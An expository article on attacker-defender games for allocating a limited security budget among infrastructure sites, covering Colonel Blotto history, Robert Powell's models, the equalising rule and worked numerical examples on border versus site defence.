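# Defending Infrastructure with Limited Resources: Attacker-Defender Games and Powell's Model

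## Many targets, one budget and an attacker who can choose

Attacker-defender games are mathematical models in which one side protects a set of sites and the other chooses which to strike. The defender, usually a government, divides a fixed budget among ports, bridges, cities or other targets that could be attacked separately. The attacker, in most of this literature a terrorist group, sees or guesses where the money went and then picks a target. Political scientists, economists and operations researchers use these games to study how a defender should spend when it cannot protect everything and the attacker will adapt to its choices. Robert Powell, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a general framework for the problem in three papers published between 2007 and 2009.

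There are always more things worth protecting than the budget can cover. The American strategy for homeland security listed thirteen sectors as critical, from agriculture and banking to transport and water, as Brown, Carlyle and colleagues note in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (2006). If scarcity were the only problem, a government could budget as it does for earthquakes, by estimating the likelihood and size of each loss and spending where the next dollar would reduce losses most. But an attacker, unlike an earthquake, may respond to reinforced buildings in one city by striking another. This shift of attacks from hardened sites to unhardened ones is called displacement, and it undermines the usual methods of risk analysis. An analyst who adds a new defence to a model and reruns it without updating the threat will generally overestimate how much good the defence does, as Bier, Cox and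 Azaiez warn in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats* (2009).

Protecting one site can harm the defender by displacing attacks to another. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, describes this in a model with two sites. If attacks on one site almost never succeed, the attacker turns to the other. If the second site matters more to the defender, the defender may do better to reduce protection at the first, even if that frees no money for anything else.

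### A game with two sites

A small example with invented numbers introduces the theory. A defender has twelve units of money to divide between a port and a bridge, and an attacker can strike once. The value of a site is what the defender loses or the attacker gains from a successful attack there. For both players, the port's value is 100 and the bridge's is 60. The vulnerability of a site is the probability that an attack on it succeeds. It is 1 at both sites without any spending, and each unit spent on a site lowers it by 0.1, so ten units make a site safe.

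The attacker cares about the value of a site multiplied by its vulnerability, which is the site's expected payoff. If the defender spends *x* units on the port and 12 − *x* on the bridge, the expected payoffs are

port: 100 × (1 − *x*/10)

bridge: 60 × (1 − (12 − *x*)/10)

This is a sequential game because the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move before replying. Backward induction solves such a game by working out what the last player would do in every possible situation, then finding the first player's best move given those replies. Here the last player is the attacker, who, for any division of the money, strikes the site with the higher expected payoff.

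| Units on port | Units on bridge | Expected payoff at port | Expected payoff at bridge | Attacker strikes | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 80 | 0 | port | 80 |
| 6 | 6 | 40 | 24 | port | 40 |
| 7 | 5 | 30 | 30 | either | 30 |
| 8 | 4 | 20 | 36 | bridge | 36 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 48 | bridge | 48 |

Knowing this, the defender assigns seven units to the port and five to the bridge. This is the minmax allocation, the division of the budget that minimizes the attacker's best available expected payoff. Moving three units from the bridge to the port would raise the expected loss from 30 to 48, even though the port is worth more.

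The solution is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a pair of plans in which each player's choice is best at every point the game could reach, even points it never reaches. This requirement rules out bluffs. Suppose the attacker vowed to hit the bridge whatever the defender did, hoping to draw money away from the port. A defender who believed the vow would put ten units on the bridge and two on the port. The attacker would then get nothing by keeping the vow and 80 by breaking it, so the vow cannot be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

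So far the game has been zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. But real adversaries may value the same site differently. Bier points out that an attacker may prize a target for its propaganda value or avoid it because the operation would be expensive, and neither consideration measures the damage to the defender. Suppose the attacker still values the port at 100 and the bridge at 60, but the defender would lose 80 from a successful attack on the port and 90 from one on the bridge. At the seven-five split, the attacker is still indifferent between the two sites, but the defender expects to lose 24 if the port is attacked and 45 if the bridge is.

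Powell's (2009) *Sequential, Nonzero-Sum "Blotto"* proves that the defender still minmaxes the attacker rather than giving priority to the bridge. In equilibrium, when several sites suit the attacker equally well, it strikes the one where an attack harms the defender least. Suppose it broke the tie in favour of the bridge instead. The defender could then shift a little money from the port to the bridge, which would make the port strictly the better target and cut the expected loss from 45 to just above 24. Shifting even less would do better still, so the defender would have no best choice. The defender has no reason to move money only if the attacker breaks the tie in favour of the port.

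Differences in what the two sides value also limit a common defence of these models, that it is safe to assume a well-informed attacker. Brown and his colleagues argue that the defender can do no worse if the attacker knows less than assumed. This is true in their models because the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, so its mistakes cannot increase the damage. It is not true in the second version of the example, where an attacker that misjudged the odds and struck the bridge would raise the defender's loss from 24 to 45.

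### From Colonel Blotto to terrorism

Games of dividing a force among several places are nearly as old as game theory. According to Paarporn and Marden's survey *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), the French mathematician Émile Borel described one in 1921, several years before John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which underlies much of later game theory. They credit Borel with solving the case of equal budgets and three equally valued battlefields in his 1921 note, but *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) dates the solution to 1938 and attributes it to Borel's work with Jean Ville. The Econometric Society (1953) published an English translation of Borel's note in *Econometrica*, beside an article by Maurice Fréchet that named Borel as the initiator of game theory.

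By then the game had its lasting name. Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum for the US Air Force's Project RAND, imagined a Colonel Blotto and an enemy who send their forces at the same moment to a set of hills. Blotto gains the value of a hill if he has more units there, loses the same amount if he has fewer, and gets nothing from a tie. With *a* for the value of a hill, *x* for Blotto's units and *y* for the enemy's, his payoff is

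Σ *a*ᵢ sgn(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero.

Moving at the same time makes a great difference. Suppose two equal forces are fighting over three hills of equal value. If Blotto announced how he would divide his force, the enemy could always win by abandoning the hill where Blotto is strongest and sending slightly more than he does to each of the other two. Each player therefore has to be unpredictable, and the solution is usually a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Finding the right probabilities is so hard that, according to Paarporn and Marden, Gross and Wagner's solution for two battlefields remained the state of the art for over fifty years.

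A second line of military work gave up the secrecy. Danskin (1967), in *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems*, studied contests in which one side must move knowing that the other will learn the move and reply as well as it can. His reason was practical: missile systems such as Minuteman and Polaris were too large to conceal. Danskin had met his first problem of this type at RAND in about 1951. One side assigns anti-missile defences to cities, and the other observes the assignment and then allocates its missiles. If *F*(*x*, *y*) is the value of what survives when the defender chooses *x* and the attacker *y*, the defender has to find

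max over *x* of [ min over *y* of *F*(*x*, *y*) ]

The inner minimum is the attacker's reply, and the outer maximum is the defender's choice in anticipation of that reply, so the formula expresses backward induction. The port and the bridge pose a similar problem, except that the attacker has one strike instead of an arsenal. Danskin's game is zero-sum, however, because the defender tries to maximize the same number *F* that the attacker tries to minimize.

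More researchers took up these ideas after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and scholars wrote many articles applying game theory to terrorism, as Sandler and Arce observed in *Terrorism and Game Theory* (2003). Brown and his colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in California came from military operations research. They treated attacks on infrastructure as Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds, and they urged civilian planners to prepare for what an enemy could do and rely less on guesses about what it was likely to do. Bier and her co-authors, with funding from the Department of Homeland Security, concentrated on the defender's ignorance of the attacker's aims. Sequential games are still a standard form, and Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) base their review of the modern literature, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, on a two-stage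 game between a government and a terrorist group.

The sequential form is appealing partly because it is simpler. A full game-theoretic treatment may require beliefs about the other side's beliefs about one's own priorities, and Bier, Cox and Azaiez doubt that real attackers and defenders reason with such sophistication. Having the defender act first and the attacker respond limits this chain of beliefs, while keeping the feature that matters most for spending, that the attacker will exploit whatever weakness the defender leaves.

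### Powell's complaint and Powell's framework

Powell's work on the subject began as a criticism of government practice. In a 2006 working paper, *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run*, he distinguished detecting and disrupting operations already under way from hardening sites and reducing vulnerabilities. The second task is slow, so terrorists have time to adjust and strike where the defence is weak and the expected gain high. The Department of Homeland Security recognised that terrorists were strategic and insisted that money be allocated according to risk. Powell argued that its method of risk management still did not treat them as fully strategic, and that this could misdirect a significant part of the money.

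In the example of the port and the bridge, such an error can arise if the planner assumes that each site has a fixed one-half chance of being attacked. Each unit of money then appears to reduce the expected loss by 5 at the port and by 3 at the bridge, so the planner spends ten units to make the port completely safe and the remaining two on the bridge. The planner forecasts an expected loss of 24, half of the 48 still at stake at the bridge. But the attacker chooses the bridge, so the expected loss is 48, when the same budget could have limited it to 30.

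Bier, Cox and Azaiez describe a method that the department used for chemical facilities. It told owners to picture an intelligent adversary trying to do as much damage as possible, yet it calculated risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, with threat estimated beforehand. Acting on such an estimate can make it wrong. If the defender rates a site as highly threatened and guards it accordingly, the attacker goes elsewhere.

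The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) later reached a similar view. It found that the probability of an attack changes as the defender hardens targets, and recommended that the department consider alternatives to fixed probabilities, including attacker-defender games. But the review committee said that specialists disagreed about which method to use, and judged that full game-theoretic methods were not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity.

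Powell's own replacement for the fixed threat estimate was a framework that starts simple and adds complications one at a time. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, takes up four settings:

1. The sites are independent, so that money spent on one has no effect on any other. The port and the bridge are a case of this.
2. The defender can also pay for border defence, intelligence or operations against the attacker, which protect all the sites if they succeed.
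3. The threat comes partly from an enemy and partly from nature. Powell's example is public health, where the same budget has to face both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks of new diseases.
4. The defender does not know which targets the attacker prefers. In the example, a defender ignorant of the attacker's 100 and 60 could not locate the seven-five split.

For each setting, Powell characterises the best allocation, gives a way to find it and works out how it shifts as circumstances change. The third setting was nearly unexplored. Zhuang and Bier (2007), who built their own model of terrorism and natural disasters, knew of no other rigorous model except Powell's that let the attacker respond, though they described his analysis as exploratory.

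All four settings leave out the private knowledge that a real defender often has of its own weak points. Powell (2007) adds it in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*. Extra spending on a weak site reduces the loss if an attack comes, but it may also reveal the weakness to the attacker and so make an attack more likely. Powell finds that secrecy generally matters more than extra protection for weaker sites when they are no easier to protect with the next unit of money. The defender then pools, spending the same way whatever it privately knows. If weaker sites are easier to protect, protecting them may matter more than secrecy.

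In his 2009 paper, Powell returns to the basic problem of several sites and an attacker who moves second. He proves that this sequential game always has a simple equilibrium in which neither side randomises, whereas many Blotto games have only complicated equilibria in mixed strategies. He also proves that the defender divides its budget in the same way in every equilibrium.

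## Powell's basic model: how to divide a budget among independent sites

In the simplest of Powell's four settings, the sites are independent. The other three settings build on this one, and most of the rival models change one of its assumptions.

Sandler and Siqueira (2008), in *Games and Terrorism*, a survey of the field, set out the payoffs. For each site *i*, *L*ᵢ is what the defender loses from a successful attack and *G*ᵢ is what the attacker gains. The vulnerability *v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) depends on the money *x*ᵢ spent at the site and falls as *x*ᵢ rises. If the attacker strikes site *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, then

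defender's expected loss = Σ *p*ᵢ *L*ᵢ *v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

attacker's expected gain = Σ *p*ᵢ *G*ᵢ *v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

The defender chooses the *x*'s, which cannot add up to more than the budget. The attacker chooses the *p*'s, which add up to one. An attacker that knows the *x*'s normally strikes the site where its expected payoff, *G*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), is highest. It has no reason to spread its probabilities unless several sites tie.

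The model makes several strong assumptions. Money spent at one site protects only that site. More defence always makes a site less attractive to the attacker. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State*, call this a simplification, because terrorists might want the prestige of hitting a heavily guarded target. The attacker strikes once, and since it loses nothing by attacking, it never prefers to do nothing. Both players know all the values and vulnerabilities. The budget is fixed in advance, and the defender has no other use for the money.

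Summaries of the model differ on whether the attacker sees the allocation. Sandler and Siqueira say the attacker in Powell's 2007 framework cannot observe it, although the defender moves first. Shapiro and Siegel (2008), in *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?*, restate the same model with an attacker that responds to the defender's spending. In a zero-sum game, the defender's best allocation is the same whether or not the attacker sees it. When the two sides value sites differently, the order of moves can matter, and Powell's 2009 theorem is about the sequential game.

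### The equalising rule

Shapiro and Siegel derive the rule by asking what the attacker would do at each stage of the spending. In the zero-sum case, where *L*ᵢ and *G*ᵢ are equal, an attacker facing no defenses strikes the site with the highest expected payoff, so spending money anywhere else first would achieve nothing. The defender spends on that site until its payoff to the attacker falls to that of the second-highest site. If the defender then protected only one of the two, the attacker would strike the other for the same payoff. The defender therefore has to lower both payoffs together until they match the third-highest, then lower all three together, and so on until the money runs out.

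The defender spends the budget on the sites with the highest expected payoffs, reducing each of those payoffs to the same level, θ. Sites that start below θ receive no money, so their expected payoffs don't change.

If the budget is too small to make every site safe, any other division of it does worse. The rule spends the whole budget, so a different division must give less to at least one site that the rule funds. The attacker would get exactly θ from that site under the rule, and gets more than θ when it receives less money. The equalising division is therefore the only minmax allocation.

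Against an attacker who chooses where to strike, the defender equalizes the level of expected payoff across the sites it funds, regardless of how much the last unit of money achieved at each. Economists usually recommend equalizing marginal returns, meaning what the next unit of money would achieve at each site, and that is right when the probabilities of attack are fixed.

### A formula for the linear case

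The rule turns into a simple formula when each unit of money removes a constant amount of expected payoff. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, write *b*ᵢ for the expected payoff of an undefended site and *a*ᵢ for the reduction that each unit buys there. After the defender has spent *x*ᵢ, an attack on the site is worth *b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, or zero once the site is fully protected. Setting this equal to θ and solving for *x*ᵢ gives

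*x*ᵢ = max(0, (*b*ᵢ − θ)/*a*ᵢ)

The maximum with zero takes care of sites that start below θ. The budget *C* fixes θ, because the spending has to add up:

*C* = Σ max(0, (*b*ᵢ − θ)/*a*ᵢ)

Lowering θ raises the total on the right, so only one θ fits a given budget.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that four sites are worth 100, 60, 40 and 10 to both players. An attack on an undefended site always succeeds, and each unit of money spent on a site lowers the expected payoff of attacking it by 1. With a budget of 60, the first 40 units lower site 1's expected payoff from 100 to 60, the same as site 2's. The remaining 20 units are split evenly and lower both payoffs to 50. The defender has then spent 50 units on site 1 and 10 on site 2, and θ is 50.

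With a budget of 110, the defender goes through the same stages and then continues. The first 80 units bring sites 1 and 2 down to 40, level with site 3. The remaining 30 units bring all three down to 30. The table gives the allocation at these budgets and at each point where a new site joins the tie.

| Budget | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | θ | Fall in θ from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
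| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 1/2 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1/2 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1/3 |
| 110 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 1/3 |
| 170 | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 1/4 |
| 210 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When every *a*ᵢ is 1, a shortcut is to guess how many sites the defender funds. If the defender funds the *k* most valuable sites, θ must be the sum of their values minus the budget, divided by *k*. For a budget of 110, funding two sites gives θ = (160 − 110)/2 = 25, which cannot be right because site 3 would be undefended at 40, above θ. Funding three sites gives θ = (200 − 110)/3 = 30. This guess is consistent because site 3's value is above 30 and site 4's is below it, and the allocation follows from θ.

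The resulting defences look lopsided. At a budget of 110, an attack succeeds with probability 0.3 at site 1, 0.5 at site 2, 0.75 at site 3 and 1 at site 4. Site 4 is the most vulnerable, but the defender spends nothing there because a certain success is worth only 10 to the attacker, who can expect 30 at any of the other sites. Site 4's value could almost triple without giving the defender a reason to protect it. Sandler and Siqueira list unguarded sites among this literature's counterintuitive findings and conclude that a defender need not strengthen every weak link.

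Sites that are hard to defend hold another surprise. Suppose that at site 2 each unit now removes only half as much expected payoff as before, so that *a*₂ is 0.5, and the budget is still 110. A planner looking for value for money might move funds to places where they go further. The formula gives the opposite answer:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 2 as easy to defend as the others | 70 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
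| Site 2 half as easy to defend | 62.5 | 45 | 2.5 | 0 | 37.5 |

Site 2's allocation rises by half, and the increase comes out of the other funded sites' allocations. If the defender left the allocation unchanged, site 2 would stand at 45 and sites 1 and 3 at 30, so the attacker would attack site 2. Sandler and Siqueira report the same result from Powell's analysis: when a site becomes less defensible at the margin, the defender has to strengthen it to forestall the attacker's response.

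The linear formula reappears in recent work on a different problem. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, study a force that protects tanks against drones. The defender protects tank *n* with probability *q*ₙ, and these probabilities add up to one, so protection itself is the budget. The attacker gains *R*ₙ by hitting an unprotected tank and loses *K*ₙ by attacking a protected one. An attack on tank *n* is therefore worth (1 − *q*ₙ)*R*ₙ − *q*ₙ*K*ₙ, and making this equal to θ for every tank gives

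*q*ₙ = (*R*ₙ − θ)/(*R*ₙ + *K*ₙ)

This is the formula from Golany and colleagues with *R*ₙ in place of *b*ᵢ and *R*ₙ + *K*ₙ in place of *a*ᵢ. A unit of protection does more when the attacker has more to lose from a failed attack. Iqbal and colleagues omit the maximum with zero and instead restrict the gains and losses to values that keep every *q*ₙ between zero and one. Without such a restriction, the shorter formula applied to the four sites with a budget of 110 would level all of them at 25 and assign site 4 an impossible −15 units.

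The equalising rule also holds when damage does not fall in a straight line as spending rises. Mathews and Lowenberg assume diminishing returns, so that each further unit of security reduces the damage by less than the last. Suppose that every ten units spent on a site halve its vulnerability. Bringing θ down to 20 then takes about 23 units at site 1, 16 at site 2, 10 at site 3 and none at site 4. Halving θ again, to 10, takes ten more units at each of the three funded sites. No budget makes any site perfectly safe, but sites receive money in the same order as before, and the reason for keeping them level is the same.

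### When the two sides value sites differently

So far, both players have assigned the same value to each site. When their values differ, Powell's 2009 theorem shows that the defender still minimises the attacker's maximum expected payoff, as with the port and the bridge. With many sites, the defender does this by applying the equalising rule to the attacker's expected payoffs, so the defender's own values do not affect how it divides the money.

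If the attacker still values the sites at 100, 60, 40 and 10, but the defender would lose 30, 90, 40 and 10, the minmax allocation of a budget of 60 is again 50, 10, 0 and 0.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the attacker | 100 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Value to the defender | 30 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Units spent | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Vulnerability | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
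| Attacker's expected payoff | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Defender's expected loss if struck | 15 | 75 | 40 | 10 |

Sites 1 and 2 tie, and the attacker strikes site 1. The defender's expected loss is 15, but it would have been 75 if the attacker had struck site 2.

The defender loses less this way than if it followed its own priorities, even though it has put five sixths of its money into a site it values at 30 and left the one it values at 90 exposed. If it spends all 60 units on site 2, that site becomes completely safe, but the attacker hits the undefended site 1 and the defender loses 30, twice as much as before. The defender could instead apply the equalising rule to its own losses, spending about 6.7 units on site 1, 41.3 on site 2 and 12 on site 3, so that it loses 28 whichever of these sites is attacked. The attacker again chooses site 1, which is now worth about 93 to it.

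As before, the budget is too small to make every site safe. A short proof compares the minmax allocation with any alternative and shows that no alternative can beat it.

1. Any alternative leaves the attacker some site worth more than θ, because the minmax allocation is the only one that holds it to θ. The site it strikes is therefore worth more than θ.
2. Under the minmax allocation no site was worth more than θ. The struck site must have become more vulnerable, which can only happen if it has lost money. It was therefore one of the funded sites, and all of those were tied at θ.
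3. Since the site is now more vulnerable, an attack on it costs the defender more than an attack on the same site would have cost under the minmax allocation.
4. Under the minmax allocation the attacker strikes the tied site that costs the defender least, so the defender loses no more than it would have lost at this one. The alternative is worse.

The defender can draw the attacker to a site only by making it more vulnerable than it is under the minmax allocation. Under that allocation, the attacker already strikes the tied site where an attack harms the defender least, without any site being made more vulnerable.

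The last step assumes that when two sites are equally attractive to the attacker, it hits the one the defender would prefer. As with the port and the bridge, this assumption is reasonable because the defender can redirect the attack by shifting a tiny sum. Here, moving one unit from site 1 to site 2 would cut the loss from 75 to 15.3, and moving a tenth of a unit would cut it to 15.03. The related literature on leader-follower security games uses the same convention, which is standard enough to appear in teaching material such as Shah's slides, *CSC304 Lecture 7*.

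The same reasoning shows why the defender divides its money the same way in every equilibrium. By moving a tiny sum, it can bring its loss as close as it likes to the smallest loss it would suffer at any funded site, however the attacker breaks ties. Every other allocation leads to a larger loss, so the defender would never choose one. The attacker's reply is also nearly always unique, or "generically unique" in Powell's phrase. The exceptions are coincidences, such as two tied sites where the defender would lose exactly the same amount.

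Shapiro and Siegel avoid the tie-breaking assumption by giving money a smallest unit. For federal spending they suggest the dollar, since spending bills use nothing smaller. When levelling would leave the attacker indifferent between a site the defender can accept losing and one it strongly wants to protect, the defender spends slightly more on the second so that the attacker no longer chooses it. The attacker can then choose at random among the remaining sites. They note that without a smallest unit their result reduces to Powell's.

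They also suggest adding more than the minimum if the defender doubts that the attacker is that rational. In the example, moving 2.5 units from site 1 to site 2 makes the attacker's payoffs from the two sites differ by 5 (52.5 against 47.5) and raises the expected loss only from 15 to 15.75. This protects the defender against an attacker that misjudges the difference by less than 5.

#### Which site the attacker strikes

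The theorem leads to a simple way of predicting the target. All the tied sites are worth θ to the attacker, so the vulnerability of each must be θ/*G*ᵢ. An attack on one of them therefore costs the defender

*L*ᵢ *v*ᵢ = θ × (*L*ᵢ/*G*ᵢ)

and the attacker strikes the tied site with the lowest ratio of the defender's value to its own. In the example the ratio is 0.3 at site 1 and 1.5 at site 2, and 50 × 0.3 gives the loss of 15. The defender wants the attack to fall where the attacker's enthusiasm is greatest compared with the damage done.

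Mathews and Lowenberg reach the same condition in a different model, where a state protects two sites, A and B, values A more, and chooses how much to spend in total. If the attacker decides only where to strike, and the state knows the attacker's values, the state sets security so that the attacker prefers A exactly when the attacker values A more, relative to B, than the state does. The state may thus do best by steering the attack towards the site it values more. They also find that the state spends more on whichever site the attacker values more, even when the state itself values the other site more.

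#### The worst attacker to face

Shapiro and Siegel add that the defender does at least as well when values differ as it does in the zero-sum game. This holds when the defender's values stay fixed and only the attacker's change. By levelling its own losses, the defender in the example can guarantee that it loses no more than 28 in any attack. An attacker that shared its values would inflict exactly 28. Against any other attacker, the defender could keep the same allocation and lose no more than that, so its best allocation must do at least as well. Shapiro and Siegel therefore use the zero-sum game as the worst case in the rest of their analysis.

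But the guarantee of 28 comes from the allocation that equalizes the defender's own losses. The minmax allocation against the attacker lowers the expected loss to 15 if the defender has judged the attacker's values correctly, but risks a loss of 75 at site 2 if not. By Powell's theorem, the minmax allocation is the better choice for a defender that knows the attacker's values. A defender with little idea of them could reasonably prefer the guaranteed 28.

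### What a larger budget changes

More money always lowers θ until every site is safe, but in the linear case the reductions get smaller as the defender has to protect more sites. In the example, one unit lowers θ by 1 when the defender is protecting only site 1, by a half when it must keep two sites level, and by a third when it must keep three level. Each unit still lowers the expected payoff of the site where it is spent by 1, but θ falls by less because the attacker has more alternative sites to attack.

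This matters if the defender can choose the total budget, as in Mathews and Lowenberg's model, where security has a constant cost per unit. Suppose the game is zero-sum and the defender values a unit of money at 0.4 of a unit of loss. The defender should then spend 80, because at that point the marginal return drops from a half to a third. Sites 3 and 4 get nothing, although site 3 is by then as attractive to the attacker as the defended sites.

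When values differ, a larger budget can also bring sudden gains. In a variant of the earlier example, the defender would lose only 4 from a successful attack on site 3, which is still worth 40 to the attacker. With a budget just below 80, the attacker strikes site 1 and the defender loses about 12. A budget just above 80 makes sites 1 and 2 unattractive enough that site 3 enters the tie and the attacker switches to it, so the loss drops to about 4.

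A large enough budget may prevent the attack. Mathews and Lowenberg give the attacker a fixed cost for attacking and find that the defender may do best to raise security until the attacker chooses not to attack. If an attack cost the attacker 35 in the four-site example, the defender would need to lower θ to just below 35. That takes slightly more than 95 units: about 65 at site 1, 25 at site 2 and 5 at site 3. This is less than half of the 210 units needed to make every site safe.

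#### Adding money without moving it

Governments build defences over many years, and spending on a concrete barrier is hard to reverse. Golany and colleagues prove that, with one kind of resource, the best allocation never takes money away from any site when the budget grows. A larger budget lowers θ, so (*b*ᵢ − θ)/*a*ᵢ rises at every site that already has money. In the example, raising the budget from 60 to 110 adds 20 units at site 1, 20 at site 2 and 10 at site 3.

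Their game is zero-sum, but the result also holds when the attacker and defender value the sites differently, because the minmax allocation depends only on the attacker's payoffs. However, the result applies only to changes in the size of the budget. If a new site worth 80 appeared while the budget stayed at 60, the defender would have to give it 20 units, cut site 1 from 50 to 40 and leave site 2 with nothing.

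The result fails when there are two kinds of resource. Golany and colleagues show this with two sites whose undefended values are 2 and 1. Their resources are abstract, but we can call them barriers and guards. Each unit of barriers reduces expected damage by 1 at site 1 or by 0.6 at site 2. Each unit of guards reduces it by 0.8 at site 1 or by 0.2 at site 2.

At first the defender has one unit of barriers and no guards. It puts the barriers at site 1, which lowers the damage there from 2 to 1, the same as at site 2. Then two units of guards arrive. If the barriers stay in place, the defender does best by sending 0.4 units of guards to site 1 and 1.6 to site 2, which lowers the damage at each site to 0.68. If it can move the barriers to site 2 and send all the guards to site 1, the damage falls to 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 at site 1 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 at site 2.

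| | Barriers | Guards | Expected damage at site 1 | Expected damage at site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the guards arrive | 1 at site 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Barriers stay | 1 at site 1 | 0.4 at site 1, 1.6 at site 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Barriers move | 1 at site 2 | 2 at site 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The explanation is comparative advantage, the principle economists use to explain trade. Both resources work better at site 1, but guards are four times as effective there as at site 2, while barriers are less than twice as effective. Once there are enough guards for site 1, the barriers do more good at site 2.

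A defender that knew the guards were coming could place the barriers at site 2 from the start and avoid moving them later. But site 1 would then be undefended until the guards arrived, with an expected damage of 2, double the worst expected damage under the other plan. Whether that risk is worth accepting depends on how long the guards take to arrive and how much it would cost to move the barriers, and a one-shot game includes neither figure.

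For larger problems with several resources, the defender cannot simply level the sites one at a time, because it also has to decide which resource to use where. Golany and colleagues turn the task into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the amount of resource *j* at site *i*, *a*ᵢⱼ its effectiveness there and *C*ⱼ the supply of that resource. The defender then has to

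minimise θ

subject to θ + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every site *i*

and Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *C*ⱼ for every resource *j*, with no negative amounts.

The solution resembles the one for a single budget. If every resource has some effect at every site and the supplies are too small to make every site safe, all funded sites end at θ and the unfunded sites start at or below θ. There is always a solution in which few sites need a mixture of resources. With two kinds of resource, at most one site has to receive both.

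Part of the single-resource result also holds with several resources. If the supply of one resource grows while the others stay the same, there is always a best allocation in which no site loses any of the resource that grew. Only the other resources may have to move, as the barriers do in the example. Golany and colleagues infer that a government that can choose which resource to expand may do better to expand the one that costs more to relocate. They add that it may need to reserve money for such resources so that it can match later increases in the ones that move easily.

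## Border defence, intelligence and natural disasters on the same budget

In the basic model, the defender pays only for defences at individual sites. In Powell's second setting, the same budget must also cover border controls, intelligence and operations against the attacker. In his third, it must cover natural threats such as outbreaks of disease.

### Defences that cover every site

Suppose the defender spends *b* out of a budget *C* on shared defences, and let *q*(*b*) be the probability that an attacker gets past them. The defender spends the remaining *C* − *b* on individual sites. This holds the attacker's best expected payoff there to θ(*C* − *b*), the level that the equalising rule achieves with that much money. The attacker has to get past the border and then succeed at the site, so its best expected payoff is

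*q*(*b*) × θ(*C* − *b*)

Shared defences lower the attacker's payoff from every site in the same proportion, so they don't change which site the attacker prefers. The defender can still use the equalising rule to divide the sites' share of the money, but must now also decide how large *b* should be.

When it pays to fund both, the last unit spent on borders and the last unit spent on sites must cut *q* and θ by the same percentage:

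−*q*′(*b*)/*q*(*b*) = −θ′(*C* − *b*)/θ(*C* − *b*)

The dash marks a rate of change. If one more unit of money would cut *q* by 2% when spent on the border, or θ by 3% when spent on the sites, the defender should move money from the border to the sites. The comparison uses percentages because *q* and θ are multiplied together, so halving either one halves the risk.

This gives the defender a common scale for measures that seem impossible to compare. In *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, Haphuriwat and Bier (2011) point out that officials may find it fairly easy to choose which targets to harden, but harder to choose between hardening targets and reducing the chance that someone smuggles a weapon across the border. They built a model of this choice and applied it to critical assets in Wisconsin. In some cases, the model's allocation was substantially better than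 the historical one.

#### Why the number of sites matters

As an invented example, suppose a defender divides a budget of 60 between border defence and *k* sites of equal value. Spending *r* on a site reduces its vulnerability to e^(−*r*/10), so each extra unit cuts the remaining vulnerability by about 10%. Spending *b* on the border reduces an attacker's chance of getting past it to *q*(*b*) = 1/(1 + *b*/10), which is a half when *b* is 10 and a quarter when *b* is 30.

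Each site receives (60 − *b*)/*k*. An extra unit of hardening is split among *k* sites, so it cuts θ by a fraction 1/(10*k*). An extra unit at the border cuts *q* by a fraction 1/(10 + *b*). These fractions are equal when *b* = 10(*k* − 1), so the defender should spend that much on borders unless the budget runs out first.

| Number of sites | Best spending on borders | Best spending on each site | Share of a site's value at risk | At risk with sites only | At risk with borders only |
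|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 4.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 11.8% | 22.3% | 14.3% |
| 7 | 60 | 0 | 14.3% | 42.4% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 60 | 0 | 14.3% | 54.9% | 14.3% |

With one site, it is best to spend nothing on the border. The first unit spent there would cut the risk by 10%, the same as a unit spent hardening the site, but each later unit at the border achieves less, while hardening keeps cutting the risk at the same rate. With four sites, the best split is 30 units on the border and 30 on hardening. With seven or more sites, the whole budget goes to the border.

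Border defence costs the same however many sites it protects. Spending on hardening individual sites has to rise with their number, because an attacker can switch to any site that the defender leaves less protected.

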